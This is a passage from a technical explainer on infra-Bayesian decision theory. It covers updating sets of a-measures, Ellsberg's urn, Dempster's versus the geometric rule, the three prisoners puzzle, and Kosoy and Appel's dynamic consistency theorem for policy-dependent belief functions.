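| Nothing (0, 0) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Half a dry ticket (0, 0.5) | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
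| Dry ticket (0, 1) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Rain ticket (1, 0) | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Both tickets (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This belief is not crisp, because no credal set has these lower expectations. Under any crisp belief, doubling the stakes doubles the value, and adding a sure payment raises the value by that amount. Under this belief, half a dry ticket is worth 0.35 but a whole one is worth only 0.4. For the earlier credal set, in which the probability of rain lies between 0.3 and 0.45, the function is min(0.3*r* + 0.7*d*, 0.45*r* + 0.55*d*), so half a dry ticket is worth 0.275 and a whole one is worth 0.55.

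Every infradistribution gives a function with three properties:

- It is normalised: *h*(0) = 0 and *h*(1) = 1.
- It is monotone, meaning that raising a reward never lowers *h*, because the minimal points have no negative weights.
- It is concave: *h*(*pf* + (1 − *p*)*f*′) is at least *p* · *h*(*f*) + (1 − *p*) · *h*(*f*′). A mixture of two reward functions is therefore worth at least the corresponding mixture of their values, which is the benefit of hedging.

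The limit on the scales gives *h* a fourth property. If no reward changes by more than ε, *h* changes by at most λ_max · ε.

Kosoy and Appel also prove the converse. Any function *h* on rewards between 0 and 1 with these four properties is the lower expectation of exactly one infradistribution with bounded minimal points. To recover the set from the function, take any measure *m*, signed or not, and write *m*(*f*) for the sum of its weights times the rewards. The smallest offset that *m* can have in the set is

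*b*(*m*) = sup over *f* of (*h*(*f*) − *m*(*f*))

where "sup" is the least upper bound. The set consists of every pair (*m*, *b*) with *b* at least *b*(*m*). In other words, it contains exactly those pairs whose value is never below *h*.

The measure with weight 0.6 on rain and 0 on dry weather values the dry ticket at 0, while *h* values it at 0.4, so the offset must be at least 0.4. No other reward function requires a larger offset, because *h* is never more than 0.6*r* + 0.4. The formula therefore gives an offset of exactly 0.4, which recovers *M*₂. For weights of 0.3 and 0.7 it gives an offset of 0, which recovers *M*₁.

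Mathematicians call this correspondence Legendre–Fenchel duality. It shortens many proofs, because one can often check a claim about complicated sets with a line of algebra on the functions. It also shows how close infradistributions are to ordinary probability distributions. A probability distribution has a linear *h*, which means the value of a mixture of two reward functions is the same mixture of their values, whereas the *h* of an infradistribution only needs to be concave.

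### Mixtures and unions

An agent can combine two beliefs in two ways, depending on whether it has probabilities for them. Suppose one weather model puts the probability of rain between 0.3 and 0.45, and another puts it at exactly 0.8. If the agent considers the models equally likely, it forms a probabilistic mixture. Each member of the mixture is the average of one a-measure from each model's set. The lower expectation of a mixture is the weighted average of the lower expectations of the beliefs in it, so a ticket that pays 1 if it rains is worth 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55.

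If the agent has no probabilities for the models, it forms a Knightian union, which pools the members of both sets. The lower expectation of the union is the smaller of the two sets' lower expectations, so the ticket is worth 0.3. Given a choice between the ticket and a sure 0.4, the agent with the mixture takes the ticket and the agent with the union takes the payment. Aryal and colleagues construct all of their agent's beliefs from single a-measures using mixtures and Knightian unions, which can be nested in any order.

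The difference matters most for hypotheses under which the agent is doomed. A reader of the 2020 introduction objected to worst-case reasoning because, in the worst case, he would have a stroke in the next few seconds, and he didn't base his plans on that outcome. Kosoy replied that the agent applies maximin within each hypothesis but has a prior over many hypotheses, one of which can cap the probability of a stroke.

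Suppose that under an ordinary hypothesis one action is worth 0.6 and another 0.5, while under a disaster hypothesis both are worth 0. If the agent gives the disaster a probability of 5%, the mixture makes the actions worth 0.57 and 0.475, so the first is still better. The benefit of an action that helps only in the disaster, such as calling one's parents, would get a weight of 5%. Under a union of the two hypotheses, both actions are worth 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer either.

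Kosoy's reply therefore depends on the agent having probabilities for its hypotheses. She says the theory assumes the worst only about things that are both unknown and unknowable. This is a sensible aim, but whoever builds the agent has to decide which unknowns are unknowable. If a single hypothesis that allows anything is combined with the others by a union, the others will have no effect.

### The meaning of a belief that is not crisp

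An agent with a credal set believes that the true distribution is in the set. An agent's belief is harder to describe when the members of its set have different scales and offsets.

Kosoy gave an example with two outcomes, 0 and 1, and a belief generated by two a-measures without offsets. One puts weight 3 on outcome 0, and the other puts weight 1 on outcome 1. If the agent ends up with *f*₀ after outcome 0 and *f*₁ after outcome 1, the lower expectation is min(3*f*₀, *f*₁).

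The agent has half a dollar and can bet any part of it on either outcome at even odds. With this belief, a stake of *x* on outcome 1 is worth min(3(0.5 − *x*), 0.5 + *x*). The best stake is a quarter of a dollar, which gives a value of 0.75. With a crisp belief and a reward proportional to money, betting either everything or nothing would always be optimal, because the value would be linear in the stake on each outcome.

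Shah asked whether some aspect of reality should determine which a-measures are in the set. The example seemed to him to start from the agent's behaviour and find a set that would rationalise it, when it should start from the facts and derive the behaviour. Kosoy answered that a crisp belief guarantees a certain expected reward if the true distribution is in the set, and guarantees nothing otherwise. A belief that isn't crisp gives a lower bound on expected reward that varies with the true distribution. It can be seen as a fuzzy property, which distributions satisfy to different degrees, and this is why the other kind is called "crisp".

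The bound follows from the definition of the lower expectation. If a plan has lower expectation *v*, then λE_μ[*f*] + *b* is at least *v* for every a-measure in the set. When λ is above 0, this rearranges to

E_μ[*f*] ≥ (*v* − *b*) / λ

In the bet, *v* is 0.75 and the offsets are 0. If outcome 1 is certain, the scale is 1 and the agent is guaranteed 0.75. If outcome 0 is certain, the scale is 3 and the guarantee is 0.25. If the outcomes are equally likely, the relevant a-measure puts weight 0.75 on each, so its scale is 1.5 and the guarantee is 0.5. The larger a distribution's scale, the weaker the guarantee the agent accepts if that distribution is the true one.

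In her answer, Kosoy explains what such a belief guarantees but not why the weight in her example should be 3. When the agent gets its belief by updating a credal set, the update determines the scales and offsets. Shah's question is harder to answer for an agent that starts with a non-crisp belief. Much of the theory doesn't require agents to start with one, and *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses only credal sets, for simplicity.

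After an update, the belief reflects the agent's rewards as well as the world, because the offset depends on those rewards. Two agents who began with the same credal set and saw the same evidence can therefore hold different beliefs if their rewards differ.

Shah also worried that the theory might confuse ignorance with risk aversion. He imagined a sequence of bits in which the even bits come from a fair coin and the odd bits from another agent, who seems slightly more likely to choose 1 than 0. A risk-averse gambler might bet a little on an odd bit being 1, while someone with complete Knightian uncertainty about the odd bits would never bet on them. But duality turns any suitable concave function into a set of a-measures, whether its shape comes from ignorance or risk aversion.

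Appel agreed that, formally, all risk aversion of this kind can be read as deep uncertainty about part of the environment, combined with an assumption of the worst about that part. For the gambler, he suggested giving the agent several hypotheses, including one in which some of the odd bits are predictable. The agent would then probably bet on them occasionally and stop if it kept losing. That is reasonable behaviour, but an observer who knew only the agent's choices still could not tell whether it was cautious or ignorant.

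## Carrying out the update

An infra-Bayesian update takes the old belief and two other inputs. The first is the observed event, written as a function *L* that equals 1 on outcomes where the event occurs and 0 elsewhere. The second is the off-event value *g*, which gives the reward for each outcome where the event does not occur. A Bayesian doesn't need to specify *g*, but an agent with a set of distributions needs it to keep its reasons for hedging. When the agent is following a plan, *g* comes from the reward the plan would have produced if the event had not occurred, but the update formula works for any *g* between 0 and 1.

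### The procedure

Here *h* is the lower expectation under the old belief, and (*m*, *b*) and *m*(*f*) have the same meaning as in the previous section. The update has five steps:

1. Choose the event *L*.
2. Choose the off-event value *g*.
3. Do the raw update, which replaces every a-measure (*m*, *b*) with (*m*·*L*, *b* + *m*((1 − *L*)*g*)). This deletes the weights outside the event and moves the value they carried into the offset.
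4. Subtract *c* = *h*((1 − *L*)*g*) from every offset.
5. Divide every measure and every offset by *P* = *h*(*L* + (1 − *L*)*g*) − *h*((1 − *L*)*g*).

The last two steps are the normalisation from the previous section, with *c* as the smallest offset after the raw update. The amount subtracted and the divisor are the same for every a-measure.

The agent can also skip the set and calculate the new lower expectation *h*′ directly from the old one:

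*h*′(*f*) = [*h*(*Lf* + (1 − *L*)*g*) − *h*((1 − *L*)*g*)] / [*h*(*L* + (1 − *L*)*g*) − *h*((1 − *L*)*g*)]

Rearranging this shows why the update keeps the agent consistent:

*h*(*Lf* + (1 − *L*)*g*) = *c* + *P* · *h*′(*f*)

The left side is the value, before the observation, of a plan that earns *f* if the event occurs and *g* otherwise. Neither *c* nor *P* depends on *f*, so if *P* is above zero, the agent ranks its options after the event as it ranked the corresponding plans beforehand. The Bayesian equation *V*(π) = *P*(*h*) · *V*(π | *h*) + *R* has the same form.

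If the belief is a single distribution μ, the expected value splits into a part from inside the event and a part from outside it. The part from outside is μ((1 − *L*)*g*), which cancels in both the numerator and the denominator and leaves

*h*′(*f*) = μ(*Lf*) / μ(*L*)

When there is only one distribution, the terms in *g* cancel and the update is Bayes' rule for any *g*. The terms may not cancel when there are several distributions, because the minimum of a sum can be larger than the sum of the separate minimums.

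Aryal and colleagues point out that the raw update is linear, meaning that updating a mixture of two a-measures gives the same mixture of their updates. The update therefore creates no new corners, so an agent can store and update only the corners of its set.

### Ellsberg's urn

In its usual form, Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent that it is not yellow. The agent then chooses between a ticket that pays 1 if the ball is red and one that pays 1 if it is black. If the ball had been yellow, the agent would have received *y*, whichever ticket it planned to choose.

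The probability of black can be any *q* from 0 to 2/3. If red earns *r*, black earns *k* and yellow earns *y*, the lower expectation before the news is

*h*(*r*, *k*, *y*) = min over *q* of [*r*/3 + *qk* + (2/3 − *q*)*y*] = *r*/3 + (2/3) · min(*k*, *y*)

Here *c* = *h*(0, 0, *y*) = 0 and *P* = *h*(1, 1, *y*) = (1 + 2*y*)/3, so the updated value is

*h*′(*r*, *k*) = (*r* + 2 · min(*k*, *y*)) / (1 + 2*y*)

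| Reward on yellow | *P* | Red ticket, updated | Black ticket, updated | Red ticket, separate updating | Black ticket, separate updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Updating each distribution separately ignores what the tickets would have paid on yellow. Once yellow is ruled out, the conditional probability of red is (1/3)/(1/3 + *q*), where *q* is the prior probability of black. This ranges from 1/3 to 1, while the conditional probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. The agent always takes the red ticket because its lowest probability of winning is 1/3, compared with 0 for the black ticket.

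That choice is right if yellow pays nothing. Before the draw, the plan to take the red ticket guarantees 1/3 and the plan to take the black ticket guarantees 0, since all 60 balls might be yellow. But if yellow pays 1, the black plan pays on both black and yellow and is worth exactly 2/3, while the red plan still guarantees 1/3. Separate updating then reverses the agent's earlier preference and halves its guarantee. The infra-Bayesian agent switches from red to black when *y* passes 1/2, which is also where the black plan's guarantee before the draw overtakes the red plan's.

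When yellow pays nothing, the worst urn for either plan has no black balls. In that urn, the red ticket secures everything the agent can still gain, so its updated value is 1. This value does not mean the agent has learned that the ball is red.

The a-measures show what has happened to the belief. The old credal set has two corners, an urn with no black balls and an urn with no yellow balls. The update turns them into the following:

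| Reward on yellow | From the urn with no black balls | From the urn with no yellow balls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Red 1, black 0, offset 0 | Red 1, black 2, offset 0 |
| 1/2 | Red 1/2, black 0, offset 1/2 | Red 1/2, black 1, offset 0 |
| 1 | Red 1/3, black 0, offset 2/3 | Red 1/3, black 2/3, offset 0 |

None of these pairs is a credal set as it stands, but in the top and bottom rows one a-measure is redundant. When yellow pays 0, the a-measure on the right never gives a lower value than the one on the left, so the belief is equivalent to a single distribution that is certain of red. When yellow pays 1, the a-measure on the left never gives a lower value, because no reward exceeds 1. This leaves a distribution with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.

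For any *y* strictly between 0 and 1, both a-measures matter and the posterior is no longer a credal set. With *y* = 1/2, the lower expectation is min(*r*/2 + 1/2, *r*/2 + *k*). Half a black ticket and a whole one are both worth 1/2, although doubling a stake under a credal set always doubles its value. A sure payment of 1/2 is now worth 3/4. These updated values rank the options correctly, but one can't read them as the prices the agent would have paid before the news.

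In this urn nothing had to be subtracted, since *c* was 0. The urn that Epstein and Schneider used, with red, blue and green balls, exercises that step too. There the probability of blue lay between 1/6 and 1/2, both tickets paid 1 on green, and the news was that the ball was not green. The raw update gives one a-measure with weights of 1/3 on red and 1/6 on blue and an offset of 1/2, and another with weights of 1/3 and 1/2 and an offset of 1/6. Subtracting *c* = 1/6 and dividing by *P* = 5/6 gives

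- weights 0.4 and 0.2 with offset 0.4;
- weights 0.4 and 0.6 with offset 0.

Red is now worth 0.4 and blue 0.6, so the agent keeps its original preference for "blue or green" without first enlarging its set.

### The value still at stake

For a single distribution, *P* is the probability of the event. For a credal set, it depends on *g*. If *g* is 0, *P* is *h*(*L*), the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives the event. If *g* is 1, *P* is the highest such probability, which equals 1 minus the lowest probability that the event fails to occur. Any other *g* gives a number between these limits. In the urn, the probability of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1, and *P* rises through this range as *y* increases.

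*P* is defined as the agent's guarantee if it earns the full reward throughout the event, minus its guarantee if it earns nothing there. Rewards outside the event are fixed at *g* in both cases, so *P* measures how much of the agent's guarantee depends on what happens inside the event.

*P* can be zero for possible events. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) discusses a puzzle due to the statistician Andrew Gelman. A boxer is to fight a wrestler, and someone tosses a fair coin. Nobody knows anything about either fighter's chances or any connection between the fight and the coin. A witness then reports that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won.

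The agent's set includes a distribution under which a match never happens. With *g* = 0, that distribution makes every plan worth 0, so *h*(*L*) = 0, *P* = 0 and the formula divides by zero. With *g* = 1, the agent would have received the full reward had there been no match. The lowest probability of a mismatch in the set is 0, so *P* = 1 and the update works, giving a ticket on the boxer a value of 1/2.

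Bayes' rule fails similarly when the event has probability zero. After the raw update, *P* is zero exactly when the set's only minimal point has an offset but no weight on any outcome. The agent's guarantee is then the same whatever it does. If it has a prior over several hypotheses, it can still use the others to choose. But if this is its only hypothesis, maximin makes it indifferent between receiving 1 and receiving 0 after the witness's report. That indifference is correct for the worst case as judged from the start, but it is hard to defend as advice to someone who has just heard the report. Breaking ties in favour of options that are better under some distributions and worse under none would avoid the indifference without lowering the guarantee.

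### Uncertain evidence and repeated updates

A sharp event is enough when the agent observes a finite history of discrete actions and observations. In more general spaces, the theory takes expectations only of continuous functions, and a function that jumps from 0 to 1 may not be continuous. The general update therefore lets *L* be a likelihood function, a continuous function between 0 and 1 that gives the probability of the observation given each outcome.

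This version follows from the sharp one by adding a yes-or-no variable for whether the observation arrived, then updating on "yes". The formulas stay the same, but for each outcome, *g* now gives the reward if that outcome held and the observation did not arrive.

Suppose the agent has a machine instead of an informant for the urn with black and yellow balls. The machine always beeps if the ball is red or black, and it beeps with probability 1/2 if the ball is yellow. If it stays silent, the agent receives 1. If it beeps, the agent chooses between the red and black tickets, which pay nothing if the ball is yellow.

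Here *L* is 1 on red and black and 1/2 on yellow, and *g* is 1. The tickets pay nothing on yellow, but a yellow ball now contributes half of the payment for silence. The black ticket was worth 0 before the test, and after a beep it is worth (2/3) · min(1, 1/2) = 1/3, the same as the red one. If the agent must hear a second, independent beep before it can choose, and silence at either test pays 1, then *L* on yellow falls to 1/4 and the black ticket's value rises to (2/3) · (3/4) = 1/2. With more beeps, its value approaches 2/3, which is what it was worth when the agent knew that the ball was not yellow.

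The agent could have reached 1/2 in two stages, by updating on the first beep and then updating the result on the second. In general, updating on *L* and then on *L*′, with the same *g*, gives the same belief as a single update on the product *LL*′, so the agent doesn't have to remember the order of the evidence or how it was divided up. The agent must keep *f* and *g* in their original units, though, because normalisation rescales the values that *h*′ outputs, not the rewards it takes as input.

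If the off-event value changes from *g* to *g*′ for the second update, the two updates still combine into one, with the off-event value

*g*″ = [(1 − *L*)*g* + *L*(1 − *L*′)*g*′] / (1 − *LL*′)

wherever *LL*′ is below 1. The two weights are the probabilities of missing the first observation and of getting the first but missing the second. For a yellow ball they are 1/2 and 1/4, so *g*″ is two thirds of *g* plus one third of *g*′.

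### Dempster's rule and the geometric rule

Two older rules for updating sets of probabilities are infra-Bayesian updates, each with an extreme choice of *g*. Arthur Dempster proposed one in 1967. Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed the other, the geometric rule, in 1977 as an alternative to Dempster's.

Write low(*A*) and up(*A*) for the lowest and highest probabilities of *A* in a credal set, so that low(*A*) = 1 − up(not *A*). The agent learns that *B* occurred and wants the updated value of a ticket that pays 1 if *A* occurs. Substituting *g* = 0 and *g* = 1 into the formula gives

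*g* = 0: *h*′(*A*) = low(*A* and *B*) / low(*B*)

*g* = 1: *h*′(*A*) = [low(*A* or not *B*) − low(not *B*)] / [1 − low(not *B*)] = 1 − up(*B* and not *A*) / up(*B*)

The top line is the geometric rule's lower probability for *A* given *B*, and the bottom line is Dempster's. In the urn, the geometric rule gives lower probabilities of 1 for red and 0 for black, and Dempster's rule gives 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black.

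The two rules can contradict each other outright. Gong and Meng illustrate this with an invented poll that asks voters which candidate they favour (Clinton or Trump) and which party they identify with. In one version, 40% of voters answer both questions, 20% give only a party, 20% give only a candidate and 20% answer neither, with the answers evenly spread. Since the missing answers could be anything, Clinton's share lies between 30% and 70%. Someone then learns one voter's party:

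| Rule | Lowest probability of Clinton | Highest probability of Clinton |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the party | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Separate updating | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Geometric rule | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The numbers are the same for either party, so learning the party always widens the range under Dempster's rule and always narrows it under the geometric rule. Gong and Meng prove that, for a broad class of credal sets, if learning about an event widens the range under one of these rules whether or not the event occurred, it must narrow the range in both cases under the other. They also prove that separate updating always gives a range at least as wide as either rule does.

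Their other main example is the puzzle of the three prisoners. One of three condemned prisoners, A, B and C, has been chosen at random for parole. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the guard truthfully names B. If C is to be paroled, the guard had to name B. If A is to be paroled, the guard could have named either, and nobody knows how he chooses. Let δ be the probability that he names B in that case. Then A's chance of parole, given that the guard named B, is

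(δ/3) / (δ/3 + 1/3) = δ / (1 + δ)

Separate updating therefore gives a range from 0 to 1/2, while Dempster's rule gives 1/2 and the geometric rule gives 0. By symmetry, the results are the same if the guard names C, so Dempster's rule raises A's chance from 1/3 whatever the guard says, and the geometric rule always lowers it to 0. Gong and Meng trace both results to incompatible assumptions. If the guard names B, Dempster's rule in effect assumes that he would certainly have named B given a free choice, but if he names C, it assumes that he would certainly have named C.

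One formula can produce both answers because changing the off-event value *g* changes the bet being evaluated, and each answer is correct for its bet. With *g* = 0, the bet pays only if the guard names B and A is paroled. Its guaranteed expected value before the guard speaks is 0, because he might never name B when he has a choice. With *g* = 1, the bet also pays 1 if the guard names C. Its guaranteed expected value is then *c* + *P* · *h*′ = 1/3 + (2/3)(1/2) = 2/3, and a direct calculation gives the same figure.

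Neither number is the right price for a plain ticket on A's parole. An agent that applied Dempster's rule after each answer would pay 0.45 for that ticket whatever the guard said. It would lose about 0.12 on average under every distribution in its set, because the ticket's expected value is 1/3. An infra-Bayesian agent can make the same mistake if it sets *g* to 1 by default when nothing in its situation pays 1 in the other branch.

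Some decisions don't depend on *g*. For example, prisoner A should accept an offer to swap fates with C, as in the Monty Hall problem. Gong and Meng find that A should swap under all three rules. The formula extends this result to every *g*. Whatever δ is, the guard is at least as likely to name B if C is paroled as if A is paroled, so swapping is at least as good under every distribution in the set.

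According to Gong and Meng, the choice of rule should depend on what the evidence means. In the boxing puzzle, they find separate updating reasonable if the witness happened to see two results that agreed. If he instead knows that the coin decides the fight, Dempster's answer of 1/2 makes sense. The infra-Bayesian formula doesn't determine which of these the witness meant, since *g* describes only rewards. If the message reveals how the world works, the agent should include the possible messages in its original belief, or replace that belief, before updating.

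### Fixing an act for the other branches

Economists reached the same update by thinking about preferences. In Leonard Savage's theory of choice, an act assigns a result to every state of the world. To compare two acts given that *E* occurred, one can make them identical outside *E*, using some shared act, and see which combination the agent prefers. Savage's sure-thing principle requires this preference to be the same whatever the shared act is. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* describes this construction as the background to Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993). Agents who use maximin can violate the principle, so different shared acts may produce different preferences after *E*. An update rule of this kind must therefore specify the shared act.

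Kosoy has said that this rule is equivalent to the infra-Bayesian one. To check, let *g* be the reward from the shared act. The agent prefers *f* to *f*′ given the event exactly when

*h*(*Lf* + (1 − *L*)*g*) > *h*(*Lf*′ + (1 − *L*)*g*)

Subtracting *c* from both sides and dividing by a positive *P* turns this into *h*′(*f*) > *h*′(*f*′). The two rules therefore always give the same order of preference, so Kosoy is right in that sense.

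The 2020 theory adds a way to write down the result of the update. In the urn with *y* = 1/2, the agent's new preferences do not fit maximin over any credal set, so an economist who allows only credal sets would have to exclude that shared act or abandon the model. The new belief is an infradistribution, and the agent can update it again with the same formula. Infradistributions also cover likelihood functions and starting beliefs that are not crisp.

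Gilboa and Schmeidler also studied maximum-likelihood updating and found that it coincides with their rule based on acts for agents that both of their models of ambiguity can describe. For example, when yellow pays 1 in the urn problem, the updated belief reduces to the urn with no yellow balls, the one that made the news "not yellow" most likely.

That is also why Dempster's rule does not work in every case. Dow and Werlang (1992) made this objection in the title of their commentary, *The Ex-Ante Non-Optimality of the Dempster-Schafer Updating Rule for Ambiguous Beliefs*, which responded to work by Gilboa and Schmeidler that had already circulated as a working paper. In the urn example, Dempster's rule always favours the black ticket, which lowers the agent's guarantee from 1/3 to 0 if yellow pays nothing.

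One could instead require that preferences after *E* never depend on what the agent would have received if *E* had not happened, since a payment it can no longer receive seems irrelevant to its choice. *A Rule For Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (2002) derives separate updating from this requirement and the other axioms of maximin. But in the urn example, the agent's choice then can't depend on *y*, so it can't agree with the original plan both when *y* is 0 and when *y* is 1.

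In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff keep both credal sets and dynamic consistency by conditioning only some of the distributions. The agent chooses which to keep based on the event, its preferences, the options it had and the plan it chose. For example, in the urn with *y* = 1, dropping every distribution with fewer than 30 black balls gives the black ticket a lower expectation of 1/2 and the red one 1/3, so the agent prefers the black ticket, as the plan requires. The plan again affects the update, but through the choice of distributions instead of an offset.

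### Errors in the calculation

The identity *h*(*Lf* + (1 − *L*)*g*) = *c* + *P* · *h*′(*f*) is a useful check on any worked update. One can calculate the left side for each option using only the old belief, then check that it ranks the options in the same order as the updated values.

Renormalising each a-measure on its own breaks the identity. Suppose yellow pays 0.3. The correct updated values are 0.625 for red and 0.375 for black. If the agent divides each a-measure by its own total weight, the urn with no black balls gets weight 1 on red and an offset of 0.6, while the urn with no yellow balls keeps its weights of 1/3 and 2/3. The agent then values red at 1/3 and black at 0.6, so it takes the black ticket, even though before the update black guaranteed only 0.2 and red guaranteed 1/3. If it also subtracts each a-measure's own offset, it gets the same values as separate updating, 1/3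 for red and 0 for black.

An agent that drops the offset gets the same answer however much yellow pays. When yellow pays 1, the raw update produces two a-measures. One has weights of 1/3 on red and 0 on black, with an offset of 2/3. The other has weights of 1/3 on red and 2/3 on black, with no offset. Dropping the offset lowers the black ticket's value from 2/3 to 0. Normalising then gives red 1 and black 0, as the geometric rule does. This error is easy to miss because the results are correct whenever *g* is 0.

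Changing *g* midway causes errors that appear only over several updates. In the example with the machine, silence at either test pays 1, and after two beeps the red ticket is worth 1/3 and the black one 1/2. Suppose the agent uses *g* = 1 for the first beep but sets *g*′ = 0 for the second. It then values both tickets at 0.4, and if it breaks the tie by choosing red, it is guaranteed only 1/3 instead of 1/2. The 0.4 values are correct for a different bet, in which silence at the second test pays nothing. Repeating the calculation as a single update on *LL*′, with *g* = 1 throughout, reveals the error.

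## Choosing a policy and keeping to it after the evidence

In Ellsberg's urn, the payment on yellow was part of the bet, so the agent knew the off-event value *g* before it updated. In the coin game, the reward on tails depends on what the agent would say if the coin landed tails. The off-event value must therefore be the reward the agent's policy earns on the branches that did not occur.

### The coin game after an infra-Bayesian update

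COPY pays 1 for naming the face shown, while REVERSE HEADS pays 1 for "tails" on heads and 0.5 for either answer on tails.

Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent's policy is to say "tails" on tails. The raw update keeps a weight of 0.5 on heads in each environment and moves the value from tails into the offset. The offset is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the policy is instead to say "heads" on tails, the offset is 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

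| Policy on tails | Offset in COPY | Offset in REVERSE HEADS | Value of "heads" now | Value of "tails" now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | 0.5 | 0.25 | min(1, 0.25) = 0.25 | min(0.5, 0.75) = 0.5 |
| "heads" | 0 | 0.25 | min(0.5, 0.25) = 0.25 | min(0, 0.75) = 0 |

The last two columns also give the lower expectations of the four full policies before the toss. Normalising subtracts 0.25 from the top row and nothing from the bottom row, then divides both rows by 0.5. In both rows, the better answer is then worth 0.5 and the other 0.

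The agent should therefore say on heads whatever it planned to say on tails. The same holds in the variant where REVERSE HEADS gives 0.1 for saying "heads" on heads. If the agent planned to say "tails" on tails, then on heads, saying "heads" is worth 0.3 and saying "tails" is worth 0.5. The agent therefore keeps to its plan, whereas with separate updating it would abandon it.

An agent that updates on a wrong record of its plan can end up with a bad policy. Suppose the agent would say "heads" when the coin lands tails, but updates as if it would say "tails". It then says "tails" when the coin lands heads, so its actual policy is to say the opposite of what the coin shows. That policy guarantees 0, the worst result of the four possible policies.

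### Beliefs that take a policy as input

The table uses two different beliefs about the same coin, one for each policy. Kosoy and Appel build this dependence into the starting belief. A belief function Θ assigns to every policy π a set Θ(π) of a-measures over the histories that π can produce. Given a reward function *U*, the agent picks the policy with the highest lower expectation:

best policy = argmax over π of E_Θ(π)[*U*]

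The simplest way to get a belief function is to take a set of environments, run each policy in each of them, and record the resulting distributions for each policy. Different sets of environments can represent the same belief, which is a reason to use the belief function instead of the set.

Suppose an agent presses button A or button B, and a lamp then lights or stays dark. The agent considers two environments possible: the lamp always lights, or it never does. A third environment, in which the lamp lights after A and stays dark after B, produces the same history as the first if the agent's policy is to press A, and the same history as the second if its policy is to press B. Adding it changes neither of the sets Θ(π), so it can't change a guarantee under any reward function. Kosoy and Appel call such an addition a chameleon environment. Belief functions remove this redundancy because they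 record only what each policy can lead to.

The chameleon is undetectable only because policies are deterministic. Suppose the agent earns 1 if it presses A and the lamp stays dark, or if it presses B and the lamp lights. Choosing the button with a private fair coin would earn 0.5 on average against either of the first two environments and 0 against the chameleon. If the coin is instead part of the environment and the agent observes it before pressing, the histories include the result, and the belief must specify whether the lamp can depend on the button.

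Belief functions can also describe a world that responds to the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. An ordinary set of environments cannot do this directly, because an environment's response depends only on the history and the latest action.

To update, the agent also needs Θ to assign a set to every partial policy, which specifies actions for some histories and leaves others open. In the coin game, "say 'tails' on tails" is a partial policy, and its histories stop when the coin lands heads. Cutting short the histories of a full policy must give members of the partial policy's set, and that set may contain only these members, their mixtures and the limits of these. The sets for all finite policies then determine the sets for infinite ones, and vice versa.

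Each policy's set must meet essentially the same conditions as an infradistribution, except that normalisation applies to all policies together. Across policies, the lowest value of the constant reward 0 must be 0, and the highest value of the constant reward 1 must be 1. Normalising each policy separately could reverse the agent's preferences. Suppose policy A is worth 0.5 and its value can range from 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the rewards, while policy B is worth 0.6 and its value can range from 0 to 1. Rescaling A's range to 0 to 1 raises its value to (0.5 − 0.2)/0.4 = 0.75, which is higher than B's.

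Kosoy and Appel also require continuity, meaning that a change in what the agent would do in the very distant future has only a small effect on what can happen now. Without it, there may be no best policy. Suppose the agent receives 1 − 1/*n* today if its policy first presses a button at step *n*. Pressing later always earns more, but a policy that never presses the button earns nothing, so no policy is best. Continuity excludes this case because a policy that first presses at step one million differs from never pressing only in the distant future, yet it earns almost 1 today instead of 0. A reward today may still depend on what the agent would do over the next hundred steps.

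### The consistency theorem

Suppose the agent has reached a history *h*. Write ρ for the part of its policy that covers everything except what happens after *h*, and σ for a way to continue after *h*. Together they form a full policy, (ρ, σ). The agent updates its belief function on *h* with ρ as its record of the other branches and its actual reward function *U* as the off-event value, which gives a new belief function Θ|*h*. For any two continuations σ and σ′, the theorem states that

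E_Θ|*h*(σ)[*U*] > E_Θ|*h*(σ′)[*U*] exactly when E_Θ(ρ, σ)[*U*] > E_Θ(ρ, σ′)[*U*]

and that the two continuations tie after *h* exactly when the full policies tied before it.

To prove this, take any a-measure (*m*, *b*) in the set for (ρ, σ). Its value is the sum of the offset *b*, the reward that *m* gives to histories outside *h*, and the reward that *m* gives to histories passing through *h*. The raw update moves the second term into the offset and leaves the third unchanged, so the total stays the same. This holds for every a-measure in the set, so the minimum also stays the same.

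Normalisation then subtracts *c* and divides by *P* as before, except that *P* now uses whichever continuation has the highest guarantee when everything after *h* earns 1. Both numbers are the same for every continuation, which gives

E_Θ(ρ, σ)[*U*] = *c* + *P* · E_Θ|*h*(σ)[*U*]

If *P* is positive, the two rankings agree. If *P* is zero, the update is undefined, and *Proofs Section 2.3 (Updates, Decision Theory)* treats that case separately. All continuations then have the same value when judged from the start, so the agent can choose any of them without breaking its plan.

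The longer part of the work is to show that the updated sets again form a belief function, so that the agent can update repeatedly. Successive updates still combine into one, and the scale factors for *h* and a further history *h*′ multiply as conditional probabilities do:

*P*(*h*) · *P*(*h*′ after *h*) = *P*(*h* followed by *h*′)

The theorem assumes that the agent keeps the same reward function, remembers its history, and knows what its policy prescribes on the branches it did not reach. Kosoy and Appel describe full knowledge of one's policy on other branches as a theoretical standard that real agents do not meet. They had not fitted the absent-minded driver into the 2020 framework because of the memory requirement. In this puzzle, a driver passes two identical exits and can't tell at either one whether he has already passed the other.

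### A consistent agent can keep a bad plan

The theorem compares policies that differ only after one history. It doesn't imply that an agent that improves its policy one history at a time will find the best policy.

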